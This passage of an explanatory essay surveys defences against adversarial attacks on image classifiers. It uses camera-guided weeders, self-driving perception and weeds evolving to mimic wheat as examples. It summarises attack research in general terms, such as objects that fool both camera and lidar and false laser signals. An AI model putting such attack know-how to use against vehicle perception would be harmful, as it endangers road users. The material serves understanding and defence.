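Replacing the rule for combining answers produced the largest single improvement on CIFAR-10. An attacker can target a simplified copy of the defence instead of the real one, and pictures designed against the copy also fooled the original. A score of 11% on 100 pictures could easily be off by several points, but not by 50.

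A check of the test attack could have revealed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have a wrongly labelled neighbour within the permitted range, then ran the original attack on the retrained network. The attack found the neighbour only 60% of the time, so withstanding it is weak evidence that a defence works.

A bug in the first version of the test let some changes grow to ten times the permitted size, which made the defence look even weaker than it was. Fort found the bug, and the corrected test saves the finished pictures and checks them with a separate program.

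Gradient masking would not help against weeds, because selection in a field doesn't depend on the classifier's gradients. Weeds are selected by the whole machine as installed, with every defence switched on, so a weed population is in effect always testing the current defence, although slowly.

### Networks modelled on biological vision

Most of these attacks don't fool people, so copying human eyes or brains looked like a promising defence. In 2017 Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli, inspired by the biophysics of nerve cells, pushed a network's units towards the extremes of their range, where small changes in the input have little effect. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge soon showed that attacks on the network had failed because of rounding errors in the computed gradients, and that a simple correction made them work again. Rademaker and colleagues tried a filter based on immune cells, but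 it stopped only one of two kinds of attack.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, which also drew on biological vision, failed on nearly nine in ten attacked pictures. The evidence for it had been unusually persuasive because the network seemed to use the same features as people. Altering a blank picture to push the network towards "cat" produced something cat-like, where an ordinary network would have produced noise. Zhang and colleagues concluded that arguments from the human visual system may help in designing a defence but are no evidence that it works.

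Adversarial training produced the networks that have come closest to human behaviour, the ones Gaziv and colleagues used to deceive people. Robustness therefore seems to bring some likeness to human vision, but designing networks to resemble human vision hasn't made them much more robust.

### Several frames and viewpoints

A system can also look more than once. Some cars already remember signs they have seen, which makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, went further and let the camera choose where to look next. One network builds up an estimate of the scene from all the views so far, and another moves the camera. Ideally, it picks the movement that makes

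H(label | earlier views) − H(label | earlier views and the new one)

as large as possible. H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one label is certain. A patch designed to work from typical positions may not survive a view chosen to settle the doubt it creates.

The researchers trained the system on patches that did not come from any particular attack, then tested it on face recognition and object detection. They report that it cut the average success rate of unfamiliar attacks by 95%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary scenes. At that rate, an attack that had worked 80% of the time would work 4% of the time. A successor, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), learns its movements without needing a differentiable simulation of the surroundings. The method needs time and a camera that can move, so it suits a robot better than a fixed surveillance camera.

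Combining several views can make a classifier more or less vulnerable, depending on how often an attack fools a single view. If a system takes a majority vote over five independent views, an attack that fools 30% of single views succeeds 16% of the time, but one that fools 80% succeeds 94% of the time. Athalye's printed turtle, which a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, would therefore fool such a system more often than one that uses a single view. Treating disagreement between views as a warning helps more than taking a majority vote.

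A second camera on the side of a weeder would catch ryegrass that resembles wheat only from above. But leaves would block much of that camera's view later in the season, and ryegrass that resembles wheat from both angles would still survive.

### Extra sensors

Near-infrared light is the most practical addition for weeding, and *Multispectral Fine-Grained Classification of Blackgrass in Wheat and Barley Crops* measured its effect. The team trained networks to detect whether a picture contained black-grass, using pictures taken in 37 fields in eastern England over most of a year. They then tested the networks on six fields not used in training.

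| Bands | Correct without near-infrared | Correct with near-infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 77.2% | 86.0% |
| Red and blue | 77.0% | 88.4% |

Near-infrared removed almost two fifths of the errors in the first row and half of those in the second. Near-infrared alone did better than red, green and blue together. However, adding green to near-infrared and red edge (the band between red and near-infrared) lowered accuracy.

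This gives limited support to Law's hope for infrared. The labels describe whole pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how well a machine could aim at one plant. Accuracy also varied a lot between fields, and was mostly lower in mid-season than late in the season, when weeding does less good. Above all, this black-grass had not evolved under camera-guided weeding, and a machine that relied on near-infrared would begin to select for weeds that match wheat in near-infrared too.

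On roads, the usual extra sensor is lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. An attacker may still be able to fool a detector that combines lidar with a camera by changing only the camera picture. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, attacked one such detector this way and made it miss real objects and detect false ones.

The protection that lidar adds to a camera depends heavily on how the system combines the two. Suppose that an attack hides an obstacle from the camera 90% of the time, while the lidar misses 5% of obstacles and each sensor raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 4.5% of the attacked obstacles and brakes unnecessarily in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both do, it has almost no false alarms but misses 90.5% of the attacked obstacles. A network that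 learns its own way of combining the sensors may perform anywhere between these extremes, and may learn to rely on the camera.

A single 3D-printed object can also deceive both sensors if its shape spoils the camera picture and the laser reflections together. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), this attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several kinds of object and several ways of combining the sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, adds that each stage of combining sensors, from aligning their data to the final decision, is a new place to attack. It also cites an attack with false laser signals that defeated all eight perception programs tested, some of which used cameras as well. For cameras combined with radar, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets out tests with eight simulated attacks on the camera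 and three on the radar.

### Declining to answer

A classifier allowed to answer "unsure" can avoid mistakes if it is unsure about the pictures it would otherwise get wrong. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with adversarially trained networks. They ranked attacked pictures by the network's uncertainty and measured what share it could classify while keeping the risk of error at 5%. With three existing methods, the share was only 18%, 23% and 26%. The networks were confident in many of their mistakes, so excluding those mistakes meant rejecting most of the correct answers too. Methods with higher accuracy under attack did not reliably score better on this measure.

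Their own method makes the network report an amount of evidence e for each of the K classes. The share for class k is

p_k = (e_k + 1) / (e_1 + … + e_K + K).

With no evidence, the system gives each of two classes a 50% share. Evidence of 8 for wheat and none for ryegrass raises wheat's share to 90%. The system declines to answer when the shares are too even. During training, an attack distorts the evidence as much as possible, and the network learns to keep it steady. Accuracy, averaged over untouched and attacked pictures, rose from 70.3% for the best earlier method to 71.8%, and a combined measure of accepted errors fell by about 15%. The gain is real but modest, and the method was tested on tiny photographs and not yet on detectors.

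A weeding machine whose classifier is uncertain must still spray or spare the plant as it passes, and how much worse one mistake is than the other already determines the better choice. Abstaining therefore gains nothing unless a person or another system can check the plant.

### Asking a person

Results from Bartoldson and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much a human reviewer could help. Three members of their team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have labelled all the other pictures correctly, people and network together would reach 90.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for the network alone.

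The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had removed any clear sign of the original object. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, since the picture now seemed to show something else. Such a picture no longer counts as an adversarial example. The sample was small, with only three colleagues looking at tiny pictures, but it shows that human review can't correct every error. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a person sees only the pictures that the system passes on, and its confident mistakes would go uncorrected.

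The number of referrals is also a problem. If a wheat field has 200 plants per square metre, or two million per hectare, and the weeder refers 2% of them, a person spending one second on each picture would need 11 hours per hectare. Farmers could review samples to find a trend, but they could not decide what to do with each plant. By contrast, careful human review costs little for a face check that refers 20 people a day.

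### Retraining

Retraining can be fast once somebody has noticed a mistake. Carbon Robotics, which makes the laser weeder, says that teaching its machines a new weed used to take about a day, but that a farmer can now flag a plant and have the robot kill it at once. Morton reports in *New AI model allows farm robots to identify and kill unfamiliar weeds* that the company also claims the new software can identify species it was not trained on. The software learned from more than 150 million labelled plant pictures, collected on over 100 farms in 15 countries.

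These claims come from the manufacturer and lack published error rates. They also concern unfamiliar weeds rather than weeds that look like the crop. If a farmer flags a ryegrass plant that resembles wheat, the machine will target similar plants, which may include the wheat itself. The company says its software judges plants by their shape and pattern of growth instead of narrow visual matches, but barnyardgrass changed in both shape and growth.

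Even a delay of a day hardly matters, because noticing that the machine has been missing weeds takes much longer. In the black-grass study, accuracy stopped improving after about 6,000 training pictures, so a manufacturer would need new pictures specifically of the plants that its machines miss.

### Distinctive crops and distinctive eggs

Breeders could make crops easier to recognise instead of improving the classifier. *Making crops colorful for easier weeding by robots* (2024) describes this proposal from Michael Palmgren's group in Copenhagen, which wants to turn wild plants into new crops. These crops would look very like their weedy relatives. Gene editing could raise the levels of pigments that many plants already make, such as the anthocyanins in blueberries and the carotenoids in carrots, or add or remove lobes on the leaves. It could also give the seeds a distinctive colour or shape,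 so that they could be sorted after harvest from similar weed seeds, such as the vetch that has troubled lentil growers. Palmgren told King that the changes could be too subtle for people to see. Nobody has yet shown whether they would harm the plant, for instance whether the pigments would interfere with photosynthesis.

Dana MacGregor, who studies weed genetics at Rothamsted Research, objects that many of the suggestions change a single gene, and that weeds easily overcome a single-gene trait. A close relative of the crop might acquire the gene by crossing, without a new mutation. Combining several traits, such as purple leaves that are also round, would make the crop harder to match. If one weed in a million has each trait, and the two are independent, 400 million weeds would include about 400 purple plants but probably none with both traits. This works only if the machine spares only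 plants with both traits. If purple leaves alone sometimes save a weed, weeds can evolve the traits one at a time.

Cuckoo hosts face a similar problem. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and many hosts throw out eggs that look wrong, which favours cuckoos whose eggs match. In some host species, each female's eggs have evolved to look alike but differ greatly in colour or markings from other females' eggs, so a cuckoo egg that matches those in one nest stands out in another. If a species had four equally common types of egg, a perfect copy of one type would match only a quarter of the nests.

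A crop variety is closer to a species in which every female lays eggs that look the same. Even if its colour is striking, it gives weeds a single appearance to mimic across thousands of fields. Seed companies could copy the birds by selling varieties with different markings. Farmers would change varieties from year to year and update the weeder to spare the new marking. Weeds that matched last year's crop would then stand out in this year's. The greatest obstacle may be that breeders would have to maintain several versions of every good variety.

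### Varied weed control

In the interview with GROW, Coleman advises never relying on one method. But two methods guided by the same program can favour mimics more strongly than one. This would happen if each treatment killed 90% of the plants it targeted, and the classifier always recognised ordinary ryegrass but consistently mistook half of the wheat-like ryegrass for wheat.

| Treatments in one season | Ordinary ryegrass surviving | Wheat-like ryegrass surviving | Advantage of looking like wheat |
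|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-guided sprayer | 10% | 55% | 5.5 times |
| Sprayer and hoe, same classifier | 1% | 50.5% | 50.5 times |
| Sprayer, then a treatment that ignores appearance | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5 times |

Adding a hoe with the same classifier kills most of the remaining ordinary weeds but hardly any of the mimics, so it speeds up the evolution of mimicry. A hoe with a different classifier would help only to the extent that it mistakes different plants for wheat, and two networks trained on similar pictures may make many of the same mistakes.

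A treatment that ignores appearance, such as spraying the whole field, does not change the mimics' relative advantage. It does reduce their number tenfold, which leaves fewer plants in which a better disguise could arise and gives seed and pollen from unselected plants more influence. To weaken the selection itself, the farmer has to stop using the camera for a season. Two years of camera-guided spraying raise the mimics' advantage to about 30, while one such year and one year without a camera leave it at 5.5, or lower if the disguise reduces the plant's seed production.
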